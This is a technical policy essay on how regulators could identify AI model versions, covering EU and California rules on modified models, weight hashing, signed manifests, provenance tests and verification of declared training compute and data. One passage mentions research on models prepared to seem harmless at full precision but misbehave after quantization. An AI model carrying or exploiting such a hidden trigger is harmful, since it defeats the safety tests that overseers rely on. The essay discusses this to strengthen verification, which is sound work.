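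The last row of the table is a fallback for companies that don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. For models with systemic risk, the Commission then uses a third of its own 10²⁵ threshold, which is an eighth of the figure for A-1's release weights. Companies that build on a model could easily lack the original figure, because the Model Documentation Form doesn't give them one for compute. If a developer doesn't share the figure, its customers may become providers much sooner.

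For most models, a new provider has to document only its own modification and the data it used. Anyone looking for the rest has to consult the original developer's documentation, and if that identifies the model only as "A-1", they cannot trace it any further. Because Model A is above the systemic-risk threshold, the company would also have to notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce risk.

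When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it may be unclear who made the modification. The Commission decides this case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The developer normally keeps the weights, so the customer's fine-tuned copy could count as part of the original model's lifecycle. A popular model's lifecycle might then include thousands of variants that its developer never planned.

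The Commission chose the one-third figure because it expects training on this scale to change a model significantly. It offers no measurements to support this and accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that institutions have used a fairly small dataset and far less than a third of the compute to materially change what an open-weight model can do. This is a serious objection to using compute as the measure, since post-training takes little compute and much of the recent improvement in models comes from it.

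The Commission has a reason to treat outsiders differently. Model A's developer could double the model's training compute without creating a new model, but it would have to keep its documentation and risk assessments current. An outside company has no such duties until it becomes a provider. The guidelines don't address whether an outsider's successive modifications are counted together, so it is unclear whether a company that trained the release weights twice, with 2×10²⁵ FLOP each time, would cross the threshold.

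### California's "substantially modified version"

SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it doesn't define that phrase. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. Smaller frontier developers must also produce reports for the same kinds of release, but they don't have to explain how they decide when a modified model needs one.

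The statute doesn't assign any state agency to define the phrase. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. The committee also notes that lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers are covered. Unless the Legislature returns to the question, a court will probably give the first official interpretation.

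A court might look to another California law, AB 2013, for a definition of "substantial modification". The legislative summary at the head of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions that law's requirement to document generative AI systems before their release and before each substantial modification. AB 2013 defines the term as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. Both of Model A's updates could qualify. But AB 2013 deals with training data and SB 53 with catastrophic risk, so a developer could reasonably argue that a model that has become better at writing poetry has not been substantially modified for the purposes of SB 53.

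OpenAI's framework has no separate test for when a changed model needs a new or updated report under California law. It lists triggers for updating a Model Report, which OpenAI equates with California's transparency report, but those triggers apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act. For updated models more generally, OpenAI "may" run lighter evaluations under the framework to find out whether the report needs an update. A reader couldn't predict from this whether a given update to GPT-6 Astra would lead to a new report.

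*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. Developers in those two states will probably face the same uncertainty about what counts as a substantial change.

In China, the trigger is instead a change in the information a provider filed, such as the type of algorithm or the field in which it is used. China's 2023 rules on generative AI refer to its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for changes to an algorithm filing, and those give the provider ten working days to report a change. A company that retrains a model may have nothing to report if every entry in its filing remains accurate.

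### Adding up compute across versions

Model A crosses California's threshold in August, when its total reaches 1.05×10²⁶ FLOP, because SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

The developer therefore needs a transparency report for the August weights, however little they differ from the June weights. It can't avoid this by calling the update insubstantial, because that argument applies only to versions of an existing frontier model, and there was none before August. If the developer trains A-1 again in October, it will need another report only for a substantial change.

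The total is only 5% above the threshold, and many compute estimates have a larger margin of error than that. SB 53 doesn't prescribe an estimation method. If the developer used a method that just met the EU's standard, which allows an error of 30%, a reported total of 1.05×10²⁶ could mean a true figure as low as 7.4×10²⁵. The developer might sincerely believe the total was on either side of the threshold, and an inspector would need the training logs for all three runs to correct a mistaken estimate.

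The compute total also depends on which weights each run started from, and it can rise without further training. Suppose the developer had started the August run from the release weights, making the June and August weights separate branches with totals of 9.5×10²⁵ and 9×10²⁵ FLOP. If it then averaged the two sets of weights, a common technique that takes almost no compute, the Commission's rules would require it to count the compute behind both branches. The shared original run counts once, so the total is again 1.05×10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 doesn't mention averaging, but a developer would have trouble arguing that it isn't a "material modification".

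California treats outside companies that modify a model more leniently than the EU does. Suppose such a company trains the August weights with another 4×10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission would presume it to be the provider of a model with systemic risk, because it used more than a third as much compute as the original training. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The company's own share is well below that, so it would apparently owe no report, even though the resulting model took 1.45×10²⁶ FLOP to train.

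### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's framework sets risk tiers from one to three for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sets no tiers for its fourth risk category, harmful manipulation, and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI assigned none of these tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach.

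The dispute is mainly about what the reports should have contained, since OpenAI published a system card for each release and SB 53 accepts a system card as a transparency report. But the number of violations may depend on which releases needed their own report. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, so a preview for outside users counts as deployment. If the July version was substantially modified, OpenAI had to publish a second report. If it was nearly the same as the preview, the June report may have covered both, and there would be one violation instead of two. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is modest for OpenAI, but the state would still need a way to tell how much the weights changed between June and July.

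OpenAI also has some room to argue about the tiers themselves, because its framework promises to use them "where appropriate and practicable". It responded similarly to the Midas Project's earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, conceding that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous" but rejecting the group's reading of it, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan and Forlini that under SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Developers also choose what counts as "substantially modified", and if a developer sets itself a vague test, it will be hard to show that the developer has broken it.

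The Midas Project separately argued that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*, which covered the Grok 4.5 launch. A release like Grok 4.5 would need a report whether it was a new model or a substantially modified version of the last one. To be exempt, the developer would have to show that the change was insubstantial or that the model was below the compute threshold, and outsiders couldn't check either claim without the developer's records.

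### Choosing a measure of change

Under the lifecycle rule, Model A's developer can fix a fault in A-1 without first working out whether the fix creates a new model, and it is always clear who is responsible for the result. If every update required a new filing, developers might delay safety fixes. The drawback of the lifecycle rule is that "A-1" can come to refer to almost any model descended from one pre-training run. After two years of heavy post-training, the weights on sale may have little in common with those the developer first documented, and the regulator will know this only if the developer has kept the documentation current.

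California's rule should cover such changes, but it needs a way to measure them. Compute is the easiest to measure. The June update adds 19% to Model A's total and the August update a further 11%, but neither figure shows whether A-1 has become better at, say, finding software vulnerabilities. Capability tests more closely measure what regulators care about, though the results depend on which tests the developer runs. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes combining a compute threshold with a check for new or increased risks, which seems more sensible than relying on either alone.

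Any such measure also needs a baseline, and SB 53 doesn't specify one. If a developer adds 3% to a model's training compute every month and compares each version only with the one before, no single update will look substantial, even though the total will grow by more than 40% in a year. The developer should instead compare each version with the one in the last published report, which requires keeping that version's weights and being able to show that they are the ones the report covered.

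## Identifying weights by hash

If a developer records a hash of its weights when it writes a report, an inspector can later check whether the weights in the developer's archive are the ones the report covered. This is harder than it sounds because a large model consists of many files, and engineers often repackage them without meaning to change the model.

### From many files to one hash

Suppose Model A has a trillion parameters (individual weights) and stores each one in two bytes. Its weights take up 2 terabytes, which a developer would normally split into files called shards. Hugging Face recommends shards of around 20 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), so Model A would have about 100 shards. The release would also include a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers the model can process, and configuration files that describe the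 model's structure.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard for identifying and signing such a release, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers all the files together. To produce one for Model A, the developer's software would:

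1. compute a hash of every shard, tokenizer file and configuration file;
2. list each file's path and hash in a manifest;
3. put the manifest into a canonical form, which means a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest;
4. compute one top-level hash from the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the whole release by one value;
5. sign the manifest and save the signature in a separate file beside the model.

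Anyone who downloads the model can check the signature, hash their own copy of each file and compare the results with the manifest.

With a single signed manifest, the files have to match as a set. If developers signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different releases. Red Hat demonstrated the manifest check by signing a small IBM model and then deleting one configuration file. The check failed, although the weights were untouched.

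The simplest top-level hash is a hash of the manifest itself. A Merkle tree reaches a single value in stages, by joining the file hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating this until one hash is left. For four files with hashes h₁ to h₄, the result (the root) is

root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The advantage is that a developer can prove that one file belongs to the release without showing the rest. For a tree of 100 shards, the proof needs at most seven other hashes, one for each level.

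Hashing is quick compared with training. At 2 GB per second, a single stream would hash Model A's 2 terabytes in about 17 minutes. Because every file has its own hash, ten streams could finish in under two minutes if the storage were fast enough. For extremely large models, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests also hashing portions of each file separately.

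### Signatures, dates and current users

OMS lets developers sign with an ordinary private key, a company certificate or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs, and throws away the key, leaving no long-lived key to steal. But most people check the signature long after the certificate has expired, so they need independent evidence of when the developer signed. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that this evidence is either a timestamp from a trusted service or an entry in Sigstore's public log. It also describes a flaw, fixed in November 2026, that let an attacker with one stolen login token keep signing indefinitely.

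A timestamping service needs only the hash. It adds the time and signs both together. If Model A's developer had the top-level hash timestamped on release day, it could later prove that the release weights existed by then. It would need other evidence to prove that it was serving those weights.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also sees value in a second signature at publication. A filing could include the hashes from both signatures, since the earlier hash links the filing to the training records and the later one links it to the product.

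NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, just before publishing them, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These signatures don't prove who trained a model. One of NVIDIA's examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's certificate confirms only that NVIDIA published those files. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google used OMS on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity.

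IBM signs its Granite language models but still calls signing "an experimental feature" that might change in incompatible ways. The instructions in IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* use Sigstore for Granite 4.2 and earlier and a conventional certificate for 5.0 onwards. A filing that cites a signature should therefore name the method and software version needed to check it.

These are all models that people can download, but developers of closed models could run the same software on their own files.

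### When the same model gets a different hash

IBM warns users not to add, remove or modify any files before they check a signature. Even correcting a typo in the file that describes a model would change the top-level hash if the manifest included that file. The separate file hashes would show that the weights were unchanged, so a filing should contain the whole manifest as well as the top-level hash.

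Other changes do affect the weight files. A weight file stores its numbers in blocks called tensors, typically one for each matrix in the model, along with metadata such as the tensors' names and shapes. Each of the following changes produces a new top-level hash:

| Change | Weight values | Hashes of individual tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weights into different shards | Same | Same |
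| Reordering tensors or editing metadata | Same | Same |
| Storing 16-bit weights in a 32-bit format | Same | Different |
| Quantization to 8 bits | Slightly different | Different |
| Merging an adapter | Different in some tensors | Different for those tensors |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model fixed. The developer can store it separately or merge it by adding its values to the original weights.

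One remedy is canonical serialization, or rewriting the weights in an agreed form before hashing them. The rules might require the tensors in alphabetical order, all numbers in a 32-bit format and no metadata. This would handle the first three rows of the table, because converting 16-bit weights to 32 bits loses nothing and both copies would have the same canonical form. However, someone would have to write rules that cover each type of model, because serving software sometimes renames tensors or joins several matrices into one for speed. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing weights "in canonical order" but doesn't define that order.

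Hashing each tensor separately requires less agreement. It handles the first two rows and shows which parts of a model changed. If a developer merged an adapter that altered only some of the matrices, an inspector could see that the rest still matched. The hash should cover each tensor's name, shape and number format along with its data, since the same bytes define a different matrix when the shape changes. OMS doesn't yet offer per-tensor hashing. The documentation for its software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), mentions tensors as a possible unit for hashing, but the software supports only whole files and parts of files.

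Neither method can match a quantized copy to its original, because quantization changes the numbers. The developer has to register the copy as a new set of weights and record where it came from. Sharif's proposal specifies a signed record for this, containing the hashes of the original and the copy, the quantization method, a hash of the conversion tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. The proposal is a single-author draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, and it expired in October 2026. An inspector with the original weights could rerun the tool and check whether it produces the registered copy.

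That check works only if the conversion always gives the same output and the record includes everything that went into it. Two of the methods Sharif mentions, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to determine how to round the weights, but the record has no field for that text. Without the text, the inspector could run the right tool on the right weights and still get different files.

A correct conversion may also change the model more than a regulator would like. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts language models to run entirely on whole-number arithmetic, which goes further than ordinary quantization. On Wikipedia text, one converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the conversion changed scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests by less than two percentage points. Whether a converted model is still the same model depends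 on whether the regulator cares about exact answers or general ability.

Security is also a reason to test converted copies separately. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after quantization, with a success rate of 88.7%. Safety tests on the original would miss the problem, and the record of the conversion would still be accurate.

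For Model A, a register with invented, shortened hashes might look like this:

| Hash | Parent | How the developer made it | Sold as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e… | None | Original training, 8×10²⁵ FLOP | A-1 |
| b04a… | 7c1e… | 8-bit quantization with a named tool | A-1 |
| 29fd… | 7c1e… | Further training in June, 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP | A-1 |
| e853… | 29fd… | Further training in August, 1×10²⁵ FLOP | A-1 |

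The last row records that the August training started from the June weights, which determined whether A-1 had passed California's threshold. An inspector can check the hashes against the files, but the parent column is only the developer's claim. Developers could attach later documents to the same hashes. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal on GitHub by ralphbean, would do this with OMS, using a model's top-level hash to keep its records together as it moves between companies.

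### Testing whether one model came from another

Statistical tests can provide some evidence about that claim. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether two sets of weights come from separate training runs. It relies on the fact that you can reorder the units inside a layer, and adjust the next layer to match, without changing the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers and doesn't favour any order, so each reordered copy is as likely a result as the original.

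The researchers measure how similar the two models are, then repeat the measurement with many reordered copies. If the models are independent, the real pair shouldn't stand out. With n copies, of which k are at least as similar as the real pair, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

so if none of 999 copies matches the real pair's similarity, p is 0.001. The researchers used their tests to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

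Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder and rescale its weights, which *FNF* (2026) notes can defeat simple comparisons without changing the model's outputs. More robust methods therefore compare properties that survive reordering, such as a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. *SELF* (2025) uses these and related values. It recognised six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, some of which an older method missed, and also detected merged models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026) reported clear separation between related and unrelated models using the singular values of just one kind of matrix.

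Pruning, which removes parts of a model, makes the model's origin harder to identify because it can change the matrices' sizes. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how models distribute their attention across a text instead of comparing their weights directly. Its similarity score stayed at 0.9879 or above for every pruned model tested, even where heavy pruning made weight-based scores fall sharply. However, *FNF* found that CKA, a common measure of similarity between models' internal activity, gave high scores even to clearly unrelated models, so a high score isn't always good evidence.

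Some tests need only a model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends varied prompts to a suspect model and checks whether it agrees with the supposed parent more often than with unrelated control models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for prompts to which a model and its descendants respond alike. Using outputs alone, this method detected 94% of the further-trained descendants of Llama 3 8B and 88% of those of a Mistral model, with no false alarms. It detected 88% of quantized copies of the Llama model and 97% of those of the Mistral model, with false alarms in at most 0.6% of cases. It also detected 64 of 70 models that people had made by merging Llama 3 8B with others.

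A developer's training records allow another kind of test. Language models tend to remember text from late in training better than earlier text, and models derived from them keep some of this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) checks whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order in which the original model saw its training data. If the order was random and the suspect is independent, there should be no correlation, so the test gives an exact p-value. The tester needs at least part of the training data, though the researchers suggest that a developer could disclose only the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests also require either a lot of text from the suspect model or several retrained models for comparison.

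The main limitation of all these tests is that showing two models are related isn't enough for a filing. Model A's release, June and August weights and its 8-bit copy are all related, so an inspector couldn't tell from a positive result which of them the filing described. Most of the tests also don't show which of two related models came first. An earlier method, MoTHer, infers which came first from the statistical distribution of the weights, but it needs access to them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), which discusses MoTHer, proposes a way to reconstruct a directed family tree without the weights.

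The tests are more useful for finding false or missing entries. If a company registered a model as trained from scratch and a test found that it shared weights with Llama, the regulator would have good reason to ask for the training logs. A finding that two models are independent is less conclusive. A-1 Mini, the small model trained on A-1's answers, shares no weights with A-1, so a weight comparison should find them independent.

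### When identical weights behave differently

A matching hash doesn't guarantee matching behaviour either. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. A developer can also load an adapter beside the original weights without merging it, so the hash in the filing still matches even though the model's answers change.

The system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message, can change its behaviour just as easily. Sampling settings control how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Even with all of these fixed, the answers may vary because computers round intermediate results. Solberg points out that the rounding depends on the low-level code and on which requests the server processes together. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and every later word depends on that one.

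A record that is meant to reproduce the behaviour of a deployed model would therefore need, besides the weight hashes:

- the tokenizer, the configuration files and the template that formats conversations;
- any adapters loaded while the model is running;
- the system prompt, and any tools the model can use;
- the safety classifiers, with hashes of their own weights, their thresholds, and the model that takes over when they block a request;
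- the sampling settings;
- the serving software, the number format and the type of chip;
- the public name, and the dates when that name led to this configuration.

An incident investigator would need nearly all of this, while a regulator checking a training declaration could manage with just the weights and the dates. Separate hashes for the two purposes make sense because developers may change a system prompt every week, which would change a combined hash each time.

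Sharif's draft includes a deployment record with the weight hash, the date, a key for signing answers and evidence from the hardware. It has no fields for the system prompt, classifiers or sampling settings. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, another one-person IETF draft, treats two deployments of the same model for different purposes as separate systems. That fits the problem better, but the draft lets a company identify the model by either a version or a hash, so a company could still write "A-1" and give no hash.

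### Hashes in AI bills of materials

Companies can record this information in a single document called an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists the main areas of such a document as models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software.

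Both formats can carry a hash of a weight file, but neither requires one. A bill of materials for a product built on A-1 could therefore be valid with only the model's name and version. Sharif argues that these formats document a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. Adding the hash and signing the document would answer much of that criticism, although readers would still have to trust the signer's statements about lineage.

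The signature and the bill of materials can work together. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean treats the OMS signature, the description of how a model was built and the bill of materials as separate signed records, which lets a company correct the bill without signing the weights again. In a worked example from Mikhalev's *AI-BOM at Admission* (2026), a computing cluster refused to run a correctly signed model because the bill of materials showed a licence that the cluster's rules didn't allow. A company could write a similar rule to refuse any weights whose hash was missing from its regulatory filing.

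### Committing to secret weights

The developer of a closed model may not want to publish even the hash. Nobody could reconstruct 2 terabytes of weights from it, but anyone with a candidate file could check whether it matched. For example, if A-1 were secretly an unmodified copy of an open model, a plain hash would reveal this to anyone who hashed the open model in the same way. It would also show competitors when the developer replaced the weights behind a name.

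A salted commitment avoids this by mixing in a random number, the salt. Reilly's draft gives the formula

c = H(n ‖ 0 ‖ s ‖ 0 ‖ v)

where c is the published commitment, n is the name of the field, s is a salt of at least 128 bits, v is the secret value and 0 is a zero byte that separates them. For weights, v would be the top-level hash. Including the field name stops the developer from presenting a commitment to its tokenizer as a commitment to its weights. Each commitment needs a new salt, or two commitments to the same weights would look identical.

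Like any commitment, c hides the value and binds the developer to it. Because of the salt, even someone who has a copy of the weights can't check that copy against c. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments as the standard tool for preventing a company from passing an audit with one model and then switching to another, provided that the company also proves that its answers come from the committed model.

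Suppose a regulator wants to check a commitment that the developer published when it released A-1. The developer confidentially gives the regulator the salt and the top-level hash, and the regulator recomputes c. If the result matches the published commitment, the regulator knows which hash the developer committed to at release, without having seen any weights. An inspector then runs trusted software over the archived files at the developer's site and compares the result with that hash, so the weights never leave the site.

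Both steps depend on what the developer has kept. Reilly's draft allows companies to delete a salt and the value behind it, so that they can erase personal data while the public record stays intact. A developer could use the same feature to make an inconvenient commitment to weights impossible to open. A regulator that accepted commitments would need to require developers to keep the salt and the weights for as long as they must keep the filing, and it would need to treat a lost salt as a violation.

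Salted commitments also have a drawback for the public. Only the regulator could see that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same weights, or that A-1 had changed in June, whereas plain hashes would let anyone see this. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could give the regulator the plain hashes in confidence and publish the commitments. There's no reason to hide the hashes of open weights. Solberg's system uses a plain Merkle root for them, which anyone can recompute from the downloaded model.

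### What a public log adds

A commitment alone doesn't stop a developer from preparing ten commitments to ten different checkpoints, giving them to different people, and later opening whichever one suits it. A public append-only log makes this much harder, because everyone can see how many commitments there are and what the developer said about each.

In the kind of log Reilly describes, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. At least once a day, the operator publishes a signed "head" containing the latest hash, the number of entries and the time. Anyone who has saved an old head can detect if the operator later changes the entries it covers. Independent timestamps make it difficult for the operator to backdate the whole log. To correct a mistake, the developer adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place.

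For this to work, each entry should name the product and the period it covers. The developer of Model A would add one entry in June and another in August, both under "A-1". An investigator looking into the September cyberattack would then know which commitments to ask the developer to open. Without those labels, the developer could still log all ten checkpoints and choose afterwards which one to present as A-1.

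Developers can also watch Sigstore's existing log for signatures in their name that they didn't make, which would suggest that someone had stolen their login. But the log publishes the signer's identity and a hash, so a developer of closed weights would have to log a commitment instead of the plain hash.

No log can detect weights that the developer never entered. Reilly concedes that a register can't catch "a determined liar", but argues that it can show who lied and when. The draft also calls for a periodic signed statement of which systems the register is supposed to cover and how the operator looked for any that were missing. If an investigator then found an unregistered set of weights on one of A-1's servers, the developer would have to explain the statement as well as the missing entry.

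## Linking the declared compute and data to the final weights

A log entry for A-1 shows which weights the developer meant, but the entry would look the same if training had taken a tenth of the declared 8×10²⁵ FLOP. To support the filing's compute and data figures, the developer also needs evidence that a particular training run produced those weights.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains why repeating the training is an unworkable way to check a developer's declaration. The regulator would need as much computing power as the developer, the developer would have to hand over its data and code, and hardware noise would make the two results differ anyway. A dishonest developer might also be able to invent a second training history that ended in the same weights. Most proposals therefore require the developer to save evidence during training, so that an auditor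 can re-run small parts of the training later.

### The checkpoint chain

In a checkpoint chain, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and writes a record containing:

- a hash of the weights and of the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next step);
- hashes of the data batches used since the last checkpoint, in order;
- the code version, settings and random seeds;
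- the hash of the previous record.

An auditor picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. The final checkpoint's hash should match the one in the filing.

The chain also helps check the compute figure. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If Model A uses all of its trillion parameters for every token, it would need about 13 trillion tokens to reach 8×10²⁵ FLOP. If the recorded batches held only 2 trillion, either the compute figure or the chain would be wrong.

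Shavit proposed that developers keep records of training runs, called training transcripts, so that governments could enforce rules on large runs at home and check each other's compliance. Without some record from the chips, an auditor can test only the runs that a developer discloses, so under the proposal AI chips would also save copies of the weights in their memory at random moments and store the hashes. The developer would have to produce a transcript that explained each copy. For a rule that applied to runs above roughly 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, Shavit calculated that inspecting about 60 of an owner's 100,000 chips each year would give a 90% chance of catching a violation, assuming each chip saved a copy every ten days on average.

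### Proof-of-learning

Shavit built on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which was mainly about ownership. Its method lets a developer prove that it trained a model and didn't steal it:

1. The developer saves the weights every k steps, and records which data went into each batch, a signature of that data, and the settings.
2. It encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes or timestamps it.
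3. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier re-runs the segments in which the weights changed most. It accepts a segment if its own result is within a set distance, δ, of the recorded checkpoint.

The verifier chooses the largest changes because honest training usually moves in small steps, while someone faking a training history with little compute is likely to need a few big jumps.

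The third step matters because a thief could train a stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Developers normally draw the starting weights from a known distribution, and a standard statistical test can check whether the first checkpoint fits it. In experiments with two image classifiers, one model's weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps and the other's after a single step.

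Later researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little compute. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that one group found "systemic vulnerabilities" and that fixing them may require a better understanding of optimization. The method was also designed to stop forgers who want to use less compute than the original training did, but a developer hiding an illegal data source might be willing to use more.

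### Verifying the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a developer who did train the model but lies about the data. Their first defence is to take away the developer's choice of random seed. The seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

where d₁ to dₙ are the items in the dataset and r is a short number that lets the developer run more than one experiment. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one character of one document, the seed changes and so does the whole order, which no longer fits the saved checkpoints. This makes it very hard to find a different dataset that would explain the same weights.

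The second defence relies on memorization. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. The researchers measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where d is a piece of training text, W is a checkpoint and loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If the developer's account is true, M should on average peak at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d.

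They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The pattern also appeared in published models with up to 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. Checking 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the training compute, not counting any re-runs. The test exposed a history spliced from two runs and checkpoints that no training had produced. It also helped flag segments where the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

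Secret additions are harder to catch, because an auditor can't test for text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of code from GitHub to a single segment, the memorization test showed nothing unusual. But the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and a re-run confirmed the problem. A modest addition to a few segments could still go undetected, and they acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. In the newspaper example, one archive would probably be too small a part of Model A's August data for these tests to find.

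### How much to re-run

Suppose Model A's developer divides the original training into 1,000 equal segments and falsifies 5% of them. If an auditor draws 60 segments at random, the chance of missing every false one is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Re-running the 60 segments takes 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP, almost half the compute threshold for the EU's systemic-risk rules.

With shorter segments, the audit would take much less compute. If there were 100,000 segments, 60 draws would give the same odds and take 4.8×10²² FLOP. But at 2 terabytes each, the checkpoints would fill 200 petabytes even without the optimizer state.

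*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to avoid storing every checkpoint. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer hashes the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A public source of randomness, such as the next block of a blockchain, then determines which segments an auditor will check. The trainer keeps those and deletes the rest. A large developer that goes through most of its data only once could do the same every day.

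*OVIG* (2026) also has the trainer commit to its checkpoints before anyone selects segments, and it fixes the batch schedule in advance so the trainer can't rearrange the data later to suit the result.

Sampling by compute alone could miss post-training. For EngGPT2, post-training was about 0.65% of total compute, so sixty random draws from the whole run would have about a one-in-three chance of including any of it. An auditor should therefore sample each phase separately.

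### Why an honest re-run doesn't match

The rounding that makes a model's answers vary also affects training, because the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't store the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1.

Graphics processors (GPUs) split each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently, so their results differ slightly. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the gap grows. *Proof-of-Learning* repeated the entire training of a small image classifier with the same data order and starting weights. The final weights were 96% as far from the original weights as those of an independently trained model. When the training was re-run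 one step at a time, the error was only 0.1% of that distance.

The auditor can allow for this noise with a tolerance, but the tolerance has to be loose enough to pass honest developers and tight enough to stop forgers. The noise also makes hashes less useful, because the hash of the auditor's result won't match the hash in the chain. The auditor has to compare the actual weights instead, so the developer has to keep them.

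Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, remove the noise instead. The trainer and auditor both calculate with more precision than the model needs and round after each layer, so their values nearly always agree. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two rounded values that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding, and the auditor copies it in those cases.

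With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when the researchers trained a 23-million-parameter image model and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Because the results match exactly, the two sides can again compare them by their hashes. If they disagree, they can search their Merkle trees for the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 checkpoints.

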